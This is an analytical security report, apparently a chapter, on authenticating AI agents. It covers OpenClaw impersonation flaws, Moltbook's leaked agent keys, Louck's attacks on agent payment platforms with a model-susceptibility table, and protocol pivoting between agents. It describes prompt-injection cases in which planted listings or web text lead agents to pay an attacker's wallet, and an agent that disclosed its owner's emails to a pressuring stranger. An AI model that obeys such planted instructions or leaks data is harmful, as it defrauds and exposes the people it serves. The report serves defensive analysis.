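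### The same fault in the list of permitted senders

A mistake like Ash's can also occur in ordinary code, not only in language models, which judge a sender by whatever text they have. OpenClaw's allowFrom setting lists the people who may use an agent. On Discord, OpenClaw checked senders against this list by display name instead of user ID, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Anyone with a Discord account could therefore take a permitted person's name and gain that person's access. The entry rates the severity at 8.6 out of 10 and covers all versions before 2026.5.7.

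Names could match because OpenClaw let owners enter either IDs or names in the list, probably since a name is easier to type and recognise than a long number. The option had already caused trouble by March. The software simplified names before comparing them, and GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) explains that two different names could end up the same, so a stranger could match an entry without copying the name exactly.

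OpenClaw had a version of the fault on Telegram too. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-28480*, it identified permitted people by their Telegram usernames instead of their permanent numeric IDs. An attacker could therefore pass as a permitted person by taking a username that person had given up. The developers fixed this in version 2026.2.14, but only for Telegram.

IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reports that a security engineer, Philip Garabandic, later found the same fault in five more of OpenClaw's connections to chat platforms. He used an AI-driven tool that learned patterns from OpenClaw's past flaws and searched for repeats. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access* identifies the platforms as Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53823* reports that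 an impostor on Slack could run the agent's tools and approve commands awaiting permission.

IANS reports that the fixes make OpenClaw compare permanent IDs. SecureLayer7 notes that on Slack, owners can still turn name matching back on through an option labelled as dangerous. An owner who does this to keep an old list working also brings back the flaw.

These records describe what an attacker could have done, but they aren't evidence that anyone did it. The GCVE record for Telegram includes a March 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no exploitation. The practical danger also depended on whether strangers could reach the agent and what its tools could do.

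OpenClaw has also misidentified the sender of messages between agents. GitLab lists a flaw in which the software stored messages from one agent session to another as if the user had written them, with no record of where they came from. An impostor would not have needed to copy a name, because OpenClaw labeled another agent's text as the user's.

### The maintainers' objection

OpenClaw's maintainers dispute the February study's account of their software. *Peter Steinberger — State of the Claw*, a set of notes on a talk by OpenClaw's founder, records his complaint that the researchers ignored documented security recommendations to make a better story. According to *The Premise*, an unofficial page about the dispute, Steinberger and another maintainer, Vignesh, argue that OpenClaw is a personal assistant for one user, and that the researchers put it in a chat room full of people with elevated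 privileges.

The project's own security advisory for the Discord flaw, as reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, similarly treats as trusted anyone who has logged in to operate the Gateway, the program that connects the model to its chat channels. It also advises against sharing one Gateway among people who do not trust each other.

The objection is largely right about the setup. In the revised web version, Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow OpenClaw's recommendation against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels. They call their arrangement a "homebrewed" system for several agents and users. They had also removed the default restrictions on tools. The damage to Ash is therefore poor evidence of what would happen to a default installation with one user.

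A personal assistant on Discord still has to recognise its one user among millions of strangers, which is the purpose of allowFrom. Steinberger's advice, as AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* summarises it, includes restricting who can give an agent instructions. But the OpenClaw versions available in February 2026 still had the display-name flaw. If the researchers had followed the advice by entering "Chris" in allowFrom, the impostor's renamed account might have passed the check. Entering Chris's user ID should have kept the impostor out.

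### Bots that borrow the names of known agents

Websites have a similar problem with visiting agents. A program that requests a web page usually includes a line of text naming itself, and that name can be anything. Infosecurity Magazine reports figures that the security company Cequence published in November 2026, based on traffic to its own customers between 16 May and 15 November.

Cequence counted visits from bots that used the names of AI agents while searching for configuration files, keys and administrators' login pages. There were fewer than 30 visits a day in May and about 1,450 a day at the peak in mid-October. Cequence blocked 37,917 of these visits in total, or roughly 200 a day. Of the visits made under the names of agents from the AI search company Perplexity, 63% were attempts to find secrets. Cequence warns that this does not show Perplexity was responsible, since any bot can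 use its name.

An impostor gains more from using an agent's name if websites give the real agent more access. Among the established agents that Cequence tracked, the share of visits that involved signing in, booking, buying or managing an account rose from 1.4% in May to 13% in November. Site owners who want that business have a reason to let known agents through.

Cequence's figures are good evidence that some bots use agents' names, but weak evidence of how common this is across the web. Cequence sells protection against such traffic, and its customers are not a representative sample of websites. Its counts also omit impostors that did not probe for secrets, such as any bot that used Perplexity's name only to read public pages.

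### What a certificate would add

Code that compared user IDs would have been enough to stop the impostor who posed as Chris, without a certificate, because Discord had already checked who was logged in to each account. The developers also fixed the allowFrom flaws without certificates. A certificate would help if a thief took over Chris's real account, because the thief's messages would then carry the right ID. It could also give Chris one identity across Discord, email and other platforms with separate account names.

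Mutual TLS between Ash and Discord would not provide this protection. Chris and Ash each connect to Discord, so a handshake on Ash's connection could only show that Ash had reached Discord. Chris would have to sign the command itself to prove that it came from him. The signed text would need to name the agent and include a time or a number used only once. Otherwise, someone who could read the channel could copy an old command and send it again.

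Code that blocks a shutdown or a change of owner unless the request carries a valid signature would have stopped the impostor even after Ash had accepted the false name, because the code does not depend on the model's judgement. Shapira and colleagues argue that an authentication layer would not fix this kind of attack, because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from other text. Their objection applies to a layer that only adds "verified owner" to the model's input.

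Chat platforms would have to deliver the signature and the text unchanged, and the owner's app would need a way to sign. It would be simpler to keep chat for everyday requests and have the owner confirm dangerous ones over a direct connection to the agent's machine. The agents in the study already had a web interface that accepted an access token. Mutual TLS would work there because the owner's browser connects directly to the machine.

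Owners would also have to register a certificate when they set up the agent, and keep the private key on a device that a thief could not reach through their chat or email account. Andy could then have proved his identity to Doug and Mira by signing a random number that their software had chosen. This would also have met Doug's objection, since Andy would have fixed the method before any dispute arose. If Andy lost the device, he would have to prove his identity to the certificate authority with evidence from somewhere other than the stolen accounts.

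Certificates can have the same fault as display names unless the authority keeps names unique and never reassigns them. If a company's authority gives a new employee the name of someone who has left, any agent that still has that name on its list would admit the new employee, much as OpenClaw could admit the new holder of a recycled Telegram username.

A certificate would let a website reject a bot that claimed to be Perplexity's agent but lacked the matching key. The bot could still drop the name and pose as an ordinary browser, so the site would have to protect its configuration files anyway. A certificate would not have helped Flux, because it would have correctly confirmed that the messages came from Flux. If there really had been two copies with the same key, nobody could have told their signatures apart, so each running copy would need its own key.

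Some of the most damaging requests in the study involved no false identity. One researcher, writing under his own account, told Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him details of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. A certificate would only have confirmed who he was; to refuse him, Ash needed a rule that only its owner could ask for the owner's mail.

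## Stolen secrets and unsigned listings on agent platforms

The impostor who posed as Chris only had to copy a name. Platforms that connect many agents usually require more than a name, most often a secret string that the agent sends with each request, so an impostor has to steal that string. Two investigations in 2026 found that stealing it could be easy. One of them also found that a thief can receive a payment without stealing anyone's identity, because the paying software relies on unsigned information.

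### 1.5 million agent tokens on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and send each other private messages. Each agent gets an API key when it registers, and anyone with the key can post as that agent. At the end of January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that they could read the keys of all 1.5 million registered agents (*Hacking Moltbook*).

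Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a database hosting company. Supabase gives each customer a key that is safe to publish if the customer also sets rules for which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook's founder, who said AI had written all of the site's code, had published the key without setting those rules, so any visitor could use the database as an administrator would. The database held the agents' keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. In some of the conversations, agents had sent each other keys for OpenAI's services in plain text.

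Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook closed the last known gap a little over three hours later. After the first fix, visitors could no longer read the agents' keys, but they could still edit posts. The researchers confirmed this by changing one. An attacker could have put hidden instructions under a popular agent's name for thousands of other agents to read. Okta's *Agents run amok* gives the simpler example of a thief using such an agent to promote a cryptocurrency scam. Both examples are hypothetical, and Wiz does not report that anyone carried out such an attack.

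Mutual TLS would have protected the agents' credentials, because Moltbook would have needed to store only their public keys, which are no use to a thief. Mutual TLS would not have stopped an intruder from editing posts, because changing a post directly in the database bypasses the handshake. Readers could have detected the change if each agent had signed its posts, but only if they took the agent's public key from a certificate, since an intruder could have replaced a key kept in the same database. Agent certificates would not have stopped a thief from using the leaked OpenAI keys.

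A certificate would not have shown that an agent was an AI either. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), said that Moltbook had no way to distinguish an agent from "a human with a script". About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and anyone could register more in a loop. If an authority had certified every applicant automatically, all of these agents would have had certificates.

### Attacks that work whatever the model

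Moltbook's fault was one missing setting on one site. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, looked for faults that recur across platforms on which agents buy services and handle payments. Yedidel Louck, a researcher at Ariel University in Israel, examined three of them:

- CoralOS is server software that a company runs itself. It hires agents from an online marketplace and pays through Solana, a blockchain.
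- uAgents is a programming framework from Fetch.ai. Its agents look up each other's network addresses in a registry called the Almanac.
- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is Google's design for shopping agents, which pay under signed permissions called mandates. Google has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The version in the study, 0.2, lets an agent buy without a person present, on instructions that the user approved in advance.

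Louck calls an attack structural if, whichever language model the platform uses, the attacker has a way of carrying it out that succeeds with probability 1. An attack is semantic if its chance of success depends on the model. Stealing an agent's secret from a log file is structural because the attacker doesn't have to persuade a model. Using hidden text to get a model to change a payment is semantic. The distinction helps developers decide where to make a repair, since a better model cannot stop an attack that doesn't involve the model.

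The study's 100% success rates apply to an attacker who is already in the right position, such as one who runs a marketplace, reads a server's logs or can send several requests at once. They do not estimate how likely a real company is to lose money. Some of the faults also depend on timing, because the software checks that a payment token is unused but marks it as used only later, so two requests can both pass the check. In Louck's tests of this fault, a single server process never paid twice. Two processes did so in 30 to 57% of trials, depending on the delay between checking the token and marking it as used. The rate reached 100% only when the requests started simultaneously.

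The study lists 33 vulnerabilities: 11 in CoralOS, eight in uAgents and 14 in AP2. Louck sorts them by root cause. Thirteen allow unauthorized actions, nine involve payment checks that do not happen in one step, and four expose credentials. Three involve registry content that the software accepts unchecked, and another three involve payment details from an untrusted source. The remaining vulnerability is a chain of three others. The sixth root cause, the only semantic one, is manipulation of a model through a poisoned description, and it has no vulnerability of its own.

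Some of the flaws fit their classes only loosely. The class of payment checks includes a missing limit on message size, and the class of payment details includes a bug that saves the wrong wallet key, which can cost an owner money but doesn't benefit an attacker.

The paper labels 11 of the 33 attacks as run against working software (nine on CoralOS, one on uAgents and one on AP2) and 20 as based on code analysis alone. Louck reproduced one of the remaining two by running the faulty function and inferred the second from the successful uAgents attack. The dataset card for the study, *aip bench* (Louck, 2026), labels one of the nine CoralOS attacks as code analysis instead. Reading code can prove that a check is missing, but not that anyone runs the software in a way that exposes the fault.

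### A secret in the server's logs

CoralOS gives each agent a random secret to present when it connects. The secret is part of the web address the agent requests, and the server logs every requested address by default. Operations staff and outside monitoring companies can often read these logs. Louck took a secret from the logs within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session and used it to connect to the server. A thief could then watch the session's tool calls, use language models at the operator's expense and submit payment claims.

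The secret in this test came from a different line of the log, where the agent's program had printed its settings at start-up. *aip bench* recommends moving the secret from the web address to a request header. That would stop the secret leaking through addresses, but the start-up line would still contain it.

Mutual TLS would be enough to fix this fault, because the agent would not share its private key. The developers would have to keep the key out of the settings that the program prints, or it would end up in the same log. The server would also have to tie each session to the name in the certificate.

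Until version 1.1.0 of CoralOS, anyone who obtained or guessed a session identifier could impersonate an agent in that session, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-30969*. The same release fixed a flaw that Louck, Stulman and Dvir had found in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025). GitHub classifies that flaw as missing authorization, according to NIST's entry.

### Listings that nobody signed

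When CoralOS looks for an agent to hire, it downloads descriptions from the marketplace and passes them to the language model without checking a signature. Anyone who controls the marketplace server, or can divert traffic meant for it, can add instructions to a description. In Louck's example, the attacker writes in a payment service's listing that marketplace policy requires all payments to go through the attacker's address.

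Louck set up a fake marketplace, and CoralOS accepted its listings. The text in those listings reaches the model no matter which model is used, so its delivery is structural. The paper also attributes the diverted payment in its example to a structural vulnerability, but that part is semantic, because the payment is diverted only if the model follows the text.

Ordinary TLS would let CoralOS detect a server posing as the marketplace, unless the attacker had also obtained a certificate for the marketplace's name. Mutual TLS would add only proof of CoralOS's identity, which is not in doubt. If the attacker had taken over the real marketplace, TLS would not help, because the marketplace's certificate would still be valid. To guard against that, the developer of each listed agent would have to sign its description with a key that the marketplace does not hold.

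Even then, the signature would only show who wrote the description. *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster by Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes an attack that put hostile text in one product description and carried it through AP2's sample software from start to finish. The attacker needed only to be a registered merchant with an ordinary shop, and such a merchant could sign the hostile description.

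Mutual TLS would help more with Fetch.ai's Almanac, which tells agents where to find each other. Louck connected the genuine uAgents software to a false Almanac and looked up a victim agent. The software received the attacker's address and sent a test message containing a payment credential to it. The sender knows which agent it wants to reach, so with mutual TLS the handshake with the attacker's server would fail before the message was sent. Fetch.ai's agent identifiers are already bound to public keys, so the sender could check the key even without a certificate authority.

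### A wallet address from whoever answers

CoralOS can also hire an agent from another organisation's server. It asks that server for a wallet address and uses it for an escrow payment, which holds the money for the recipient on the blockchain. CoralOS does not check that the address belongs to the organisation it meant to pay. Louck ran the code from version 1.4.0 against a fake server, and CoralOS accepted the attacker's address. It also accepted an address that Louck supplied directly when starting a session.

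The payer's signature does not prevent this. If W is the wallet address, the payment carries the first of the following signatures, and the second is missing:

payer signs: (amount, W)

supplier signs: (supplier's name, W, expiry date)

The first signature is valid for any W the payer's software inserts, including a thief's. CoralOS would need to verify the second signature before making the first, using the public key of the supplier it had chosen rather than a key from whichever server answered.

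Mutual TLS would stop a false server from posing as the supplier's, because CoralOS would know which name to expect, but it would not stop a thief who broke into the real server and changed the wallet address there. *aip bench* recommends that the server sign the address with its long-term key, but an intruder might be able to use that key too. The supplier could more safely sign the address on another machine, which is practical because wallet addresses seldom change. No signature would help if the supplier itself were a fraud, because the address would really be its own.

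### How the three faults combine

Louck chained the three faults in a single run. The false marketplace supplied a payment agent whose description contained hidden instructions. When CoralOS launched the agent, the agent's secret appeared in the log, and the attacker used that secret to enter the session. When CoralOS asked where to send the money, a false server gave the attacker's wallet address. An auditor would have found nothing wrong with the signatures, because the payer's own software signs the payment and the secret is genuine.

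The wallet step alone would divert the money. The other two steps let the attacker see the session and try to influence the model.

Louck created wallets on Solana's test network but could not get enough free test coins to complete a transfer, so the run got only as far as a payment request containing the attacker's address. The code passes that address straight to the escrow, so a transfer would very probably have followed.

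*aip bench* instead describes a middle step in which the model follows the hidden instructions and registers a new tool, which exposes the secret to the attacker. That chain would fail if the model ignored the instructions, so it would be semantic by Louck's own definition.

### Eight models and a poisoned listing

To measure the semantic part, Louck gave eight models a listing with the attacker's address in it and recorded which wallet each model chose for the payment. A trial counted as a successful attack only if the model selected the attacker's address, not if it quoted the address in a refusal. The hidden text was written as a compliance rule, a technical override or a claim of authority. Each version ran 20 times at each of three settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The 180 trials per model, 1,440 in all, cost a total of 72 US cents.

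| Model | Chose the attacker's wallet | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 98–100% |
| Mistral Large | 99% | 97–100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 61–74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 6–15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0–2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0–2% |

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 180 trials as independent. There were only three wordings, and a model at temperature zero gives almost the same answer to each wording every time. The totals also don't quite agree, since Louck reports that each wording succeeded in 48 to 56% of trials but the rates in the table average 47%. *aip bench* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a rate of 2% and lists a smaller Mistral model. These problems don't change the broad pattern that some models nearly always obeyed and others almost never did.

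Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the text as a prompt injection, and Claude 3 Haiku objected to the changed recipient. Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't use the address but didn't mention it either, so a user would not have learned that someone had tampered with the listing.

Louck concludes that alignment training, not size, determines whether a model resists. Claude 3 Haiku's result shows that a small, cheap model can resist, but the study did not vary alignment training on its own. The eight models also differ in maker, age, size and training data, and GPT-4o had safety training too.

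Four of the eight models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3) date from 2024. The high rates are therefore better evidence about older, cheaper models that companies may still be running than about the best models of 2026. But the role-spoofing tests by Edelman and colleagues showed that newer models are vulnerable too.

### Signatures that AP2's sample code does not check

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and requires developers to treat every model and agent as a possible attacker. Under AP2, the user signs a mandate that limits what the agent may spend and whom it may pay. The merchant signs its offer, and the companies that handle the payment check the user's signature and the limits. A manipulated agent might still buy the wrong thing, but it should not be able to exceed the mandate's limits.

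The protection depends on code that carries out these checks, and Louck found three places where AP2's Python sample code omits one. In the first, if the file of trusted root certificates is missing, the code ends up with an empty list of roots and skips the whole chain check. It then accepts a mandate under a certificate that the attacker issued to itself. Adding more certificates would not help, because the code never checks the ones it receives. *aip bench* states that the root certificate file is missing from the default installation and recommends that the software refuse to start without it.

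The merchant's tools, including the one that completes a purchase, accept calls from anyone. When Louck called them without logging in, the server replied that it could not find the mandate, so the request had already passed the point where the server should have checked for a login. The service that issues payment credentials checks that the mandate is valid but not who presents it, so anyone with a copy can use it, as with a bearer secret. Mutual TLS would fix both faults if each service also had a list of the callers it should accept.

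AP2's sample code in Go, another programming language, handles all three correctly. The other 11 AP2 vulnerabilities are either in both versions or in the specification, and Louck argues that mutual TLS would not fix them. One of them lets two simultaneous requests redeem the same payment token, which could happen even if both requests came from properly authenticated agents.

Another is that the specification doesn't enforce limits on the payee, which matter most against a thief who substitutes a wallet address. AP2's security page, however, claims that checking the mandate's constraints keeps both amounts and payees within the authorized limits.

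### Replies from the platforms

Louck notified all three projects on 6 July 2026 and planned to publish the exact code locations and working attacks on 4 October. *aip bench* has placeholders with the October date in place of the code locations. Google's reward programme for open-source flaws declined the AP2 reports, citing their tier, but that decision does not settle whether the flaws are real. Three GitHub security advisories cover AP2 separately. CoralOS and Fetch.ai had not given a substantive reply when the paper came out at the end of July.

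CoralOS 1.4.0 fixed one of the 11 vulnerabilities, a budget check that two requests could pass at once, and left the code behind the other ten unchanged. The company knows this research group, since its blog carries *The Security Dichotomy in Agent Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir's summary of their 2025 study.

### What PCAT blocks

Louck also built a defence called PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust), a program that sits between the agents and the services they use. Every web request passes through it, so the platforms' own code doesn't have to change. PCAT makes five checks.

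1. Registries must sign their responses, together with the time and a number used only once. PCAT blocks a response that is unsigned or has an invalid signature, and accepts each genuine one only once within a 30-second window. This stopped the false marketplace and the false Almanac.
2. A request that contains a wallet address needs proof of the sender's identity. PCAT looks up the sender's public key in a document on the sender's website and checks that the wallet belongs to that identity. It blocked all six kinds of false request in the test, including one from a revoked identity. If the operator has not set up the lookup service, PCAT only logs the request and lets it through.
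3. PCAT blocks requests that a hostile website triggers through a user's browser, as well as redirects to sites that are not on an approved list. When it finds a secret in a web address, it only warns, because the platform has to move the secret.
4. PCAT checks a budget and deducts the payment in a single step. When three requests for 60 units each arrived at once against a budget of 100, one succeeded. Four copies of PCAT that shared a database allowed no double payment in 200 trials.
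5. A call to a sensitive tool must carry an identity token, and the caller must be on that tool's list. This blocked the unauthorized calls to AP2's merchant and credential services. The token is itself a bearer secret, and taking the caller's name from a client certificate would be safer.

Louck reports that PCAT reduced the attack success rate to zero in four of the five structural classes. This result covers only attacks that pass through PCAT, and 14 of the 33 vulnerabilities lie elsewhere, for example in key storage, local files or CoralOS's own calls to language models.

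| Root cause | Vulnerabilities | Outside PCAT's reach | Reported result for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned registry content | 3 | 0 | reduced to zero |
| Unverified payment details | 3 | 1 | reduced to zero |
| Exposed credentials | 4 | 3 | warning only |
| Payment checks not in one step | 9 | 2 | reduced to zero |
| Missing authorization | 13 | 8 | reduced to zero |

PCAT thus covers only five of the 13 authorization faults and misses the other eight, including AP2's skipped certificate check. It stopped ten of the 11 named vulnerabilities for which Louck gives test results. In a separate test, it let through all 10,000 harmless requests, and it took about 0.2 milliseconds to verify a signature. Louck designed the attacks, the harmless requests and the defence, and recommends an outside review before anyone deploys PCAT.

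The first two checks also need work from other people, even though PCAT doesn't change the platforms' code. Registries would have to start signing their responses, and someone would have to run the identity lookup and handle revoked keys. A certificate authority would require much the same effort. The first check also accepts anything the registry signs, so an attacker who had stolen the registry's key could sign false listings. Louck suggests preventing this by having the developer of each listed agent sign too.

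PCAT does not evaluate the instructions in a listing. If a registered developer writes hostile ones into a properly signed description, PCAT delivers them to the model unchanged.

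## Instructions passed on by a trusted agent

A hostile instruction can spread past the first model that reads it, because agents turn what they read into requests to other agents. In October 2026, news outlets reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated this in systems connected with several large organisations. An attacker's instruction reached one agent, which passed it to a second as an ordinary task. The second agent carried it out with its own authority, though it might have refused the same request from the attacker, as Llama 4 did in the Calabria experiment.

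Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting, because the instruction enters through one communication protocol and causes harm through another. The two main protocols are A2A and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers both vulnerable to similar threats, including hostile text in the descriptions of tools and agents.

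### The disclosure and the fixes

Mohiuddin had published the idea months earlier. His preprint of 24 May, *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), presents three scenarios. In the first, an attacker who got in through MCP uses A2A to gain further privileges because one agent implicitly trusts another. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and adds capabilities on the MCP side. In the third, text that arrives through one protocol changes an agent's behaviour in another. Certificates could stop the impersonation in the second scenario, but the other two don't require a false identity.

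In June he submitted a draft, under the surname Syed, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a chain of four steps. An instruction enters content that an agent reads. The agent calls an MCP tool on an internal service, then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which "inherits the originating agent's trust". The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft reports no test of this chain. It also describes a scanner for individual faults in MCP servers, which Syed had tried only on test servers that imitate those faults.

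The October reports claim more. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) names JPMorgan Chase, the security company Rapid7, the database company Weaviate and French government bodies as places where the problem was found over five months. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) adds Google and the US federal government. But iXBT describes the targets only as systems connected with these organisations, so it is unclear whether, for example, JPMorgan's own agents obeyed a planted instruction. It also describes two fixes, one for a Google product and one for a Rapid7 product, each of which repairs a fault in a single tool.

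The more serious fault was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. Google's own record, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), credits Mohiuddin with finding it and rates its severity 8 out of 10. The toolbox followed redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker or a hostile prompt could make it contact addresses inside a company's network that outsiders cannot reach. The record covers versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and mentions no second agent. When Google published it on 31 July, CISA's assessment listed no exploitation.

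Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* that Google fixed the vulnerability in version 1.5.0. The fault in Rapid7's Bulk Export MCP, which scored only 2.7, let an attacker insert data into a query. Rapid7 fixed it in September.

Both faults needed fixing, but the vendors' fixes don't change how one agent treats a request from another. If a forwarded instruction asks for something the tool is supposed to do, such as reading a customer database, the repaired tool will still do it. The fixes are therefore good evidence that Mohiuddin found real flaws, but much weaker evidence that agents passed instructions to one another inside these organisations.

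### Hardy's confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it stored usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

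Tymshare kept its billing records in a directory where the compiler had permission to write. One user named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. Because the compiler had that permission, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The user could not write to the billing file directly, but the compiler could, and nobody had tampered with the compiler. Hardy concluded that it held authority from both the user and Tymshare, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using when it opened a file. Stronger proof of the compiler's identity would not have helped, because the operating system had already identified it correctly.

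Hardy's remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give. The compiler would keep its own capability for the statistics file and use it only to write statistics.

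Google's toolbox had much the same flaw as the compiler. Its authority came from its position inside the network, and whoever supplied the address chose where that authority was used.

MCP already has a rule against one form of the problem. According to PolicyLayer, a company that sells controls for agents, the June 2025 specification requires servers to reject access tokens meant for a different server. (Syed's draft is therefore wrong to claim that MCP has no binding security requirements.) The rule stops a server from reusing a client's token elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending a harmful request to the right server with the right token.

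### How the payments agent comes to pay

In the purchasing example, suppose the research agent reads a page to which an attacker has added a sentence stating that renewals require a deposit of 4,000 euros to a certain account. The research agent lists the deposit as a step in its report. The planning agent has been told to renew the licence, so it asks the payments agent to transfer 4,000 euros. The payments agent checks the certificate, finds the planning agent on its list, sees that the amount is under 5,000 euros, and pays.

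Here, the page causes a payment that no employee asked for. This goes further than the earlier version of the example, in which a false account number on the page changed who received a payment the employee wanted.

The attacker's text could also come from a tool instead of a web page. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security company Ox Security found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. That figure is not a share of all MCP servers.

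By the time the request reaches the payments agent, it may look completely normal, because the planning agent has written an ordinary request for a deposit that leaves out the attacker's sentence. A filter that searches messages for hidden instructions would find none. As Infobae points out, these attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

Mutual TLS gives the agents two separate proofs:

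research agent → planning agent: "this report came from research"

planning agent → payments agent: "this request came from planner"

The payments agent gets only the second. Even a complete list of the agents involved would not be enough, because the list would be the same for a genuine renewal and for the attacker's deposit. The payments agent would also need to know that the idea of paying a deposit came from a web page.

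In a hypothetical example in SC Media, similar to EchoLeak, hidden text in a PDF leads an agent to reset a customer's password. The agent's credentials are valid and the record of who delegated what is intact, but neither prevents the reset.

A flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, resembles the purchasing example more closely than the toolbox flaw does. PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* explains that the authorization model checked each agent separately but did not pass along the source of an instruction, or the limits on delegated authority, through the whole chain of agents. An instruction from an anonymous outside contributor could therefore look like an internal message. PointGuard, which sells AI security products, says the flaw has been fixed and nobody has confirmed an attack on a live system.

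Losing the origin of an instruction also makes an attack hard to investigate. Microsoft Research observed a network of agents acting for different people and found that information could pass through chains of unaware agents, so no single agent could easily tell where an attack had started.

### A new attack or prompt injection with an extra step

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec regards protocol pivoting as essentially a kind of prompt injection, iXBT reports. Others had described most of the parts of protocol pivoting before Mohiuddin. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrated a tool with a reassuring name that hijacked a whole system by adding hostile text to a web-browsing agent's response. *One Agent to Rule Them All* warned that A2A systems could copy an outside agent's description into another agent's instructions. Two months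 before Mohiuddin's preprint, *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examined the points where software translates between MCP, A2A and an older protocol.

trackr.live's *The Confused Deputy Returns* (2026) goes back further and compares MCP's trust model to that of operating systems in 1973. Syed's draft also acknowledges earlier work on pivoting within MCP, and claims only the movement between protocols as its focus.

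Schneider (2026), by contrast, argues in *AI agents as attack pivots* that agents create a new form of lateral movement, where an intruder moves from one system to the next inside an organisation. Intruders usually need stolen credentials or a new network path to do this, but an agent already connects the systems and has permission to use them.

The case for a new class of attack is weak. In the purchasing example, the deposit would still go out if all three agents used A2A, so the attack doesn't depend on the change of protocol. The change could matter where one protocol has a field for an instruction's origin and the other does not, because the software that translates between them might drop the origin.

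Calling the problem just prompt injection suggests that the defence is to make the research agent harder to fool. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH trained two small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Ready-made attacks then succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers had picked because simple attacks had already succeeded on them.

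More training data did not always help. When the researchers retrained one model on 7,132 successful attacks, new attacks hijacked it in up to 47.5% of the 40 tasks, compared with 27.5% for a version trained on 4,282 attacks from another tool. The researchers think many attacks in the larger set were rewordings of the same few tricks. Filtering out suspicious documents can also remove data the agent needs. For this reason, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one attack.

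A research agent reads many pages, so even a low failure rate will let some instructions through. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed about 39% of the time. Vervier is right about the first step, but hardening the model that reads the page cannot be the only defence. The payments agent also needs a way to reject a properly formed request from an agent that has already been deceived.

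The payments agent sees only the planning agent's request, not the employee's, so it can't compare each action with what the employee asked for, which would be a good check.

### What would have to travel with the request

The payments agent would need the employee's original request, any limits the employee set, and the source of each part of the transfer. It could then apply a different rule to each part.

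| Part of the transfer | Acceptable source | Source in the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay a deposit | An employee | Web page | Refuse |
| Amount | Any source, up to 5,000 euros | Web page | Accept |
| Account number | The company's supplier records | Web page | Refuse |

A single label for the whole request would be simpler. Software could give every message the lowest trust level of anything its author had read:

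trust(request) = min(trust(employee's goal), trust(research report))

This would catch the deposit but also give every genuine renewal the lowest level, because the price always comes from the web. The payments agent would have to refuse or accept all of them.

Separate labels are harder to produce because a language model mixes everything it reads, and no software can reliably trace each part of its answer to the sentence that led to it. Asking the planning agent to name its sources would also be unsafe, since planted text can contain instructions to lie, as in the role-spoofing tests. Trail of Bits recommends validation that does not depend on the language model. In this example, ordinary code could send the employee's request to the payments agent unchanged and look up the account number in the supplier records, so that the planning agent never writes the request or the account number.

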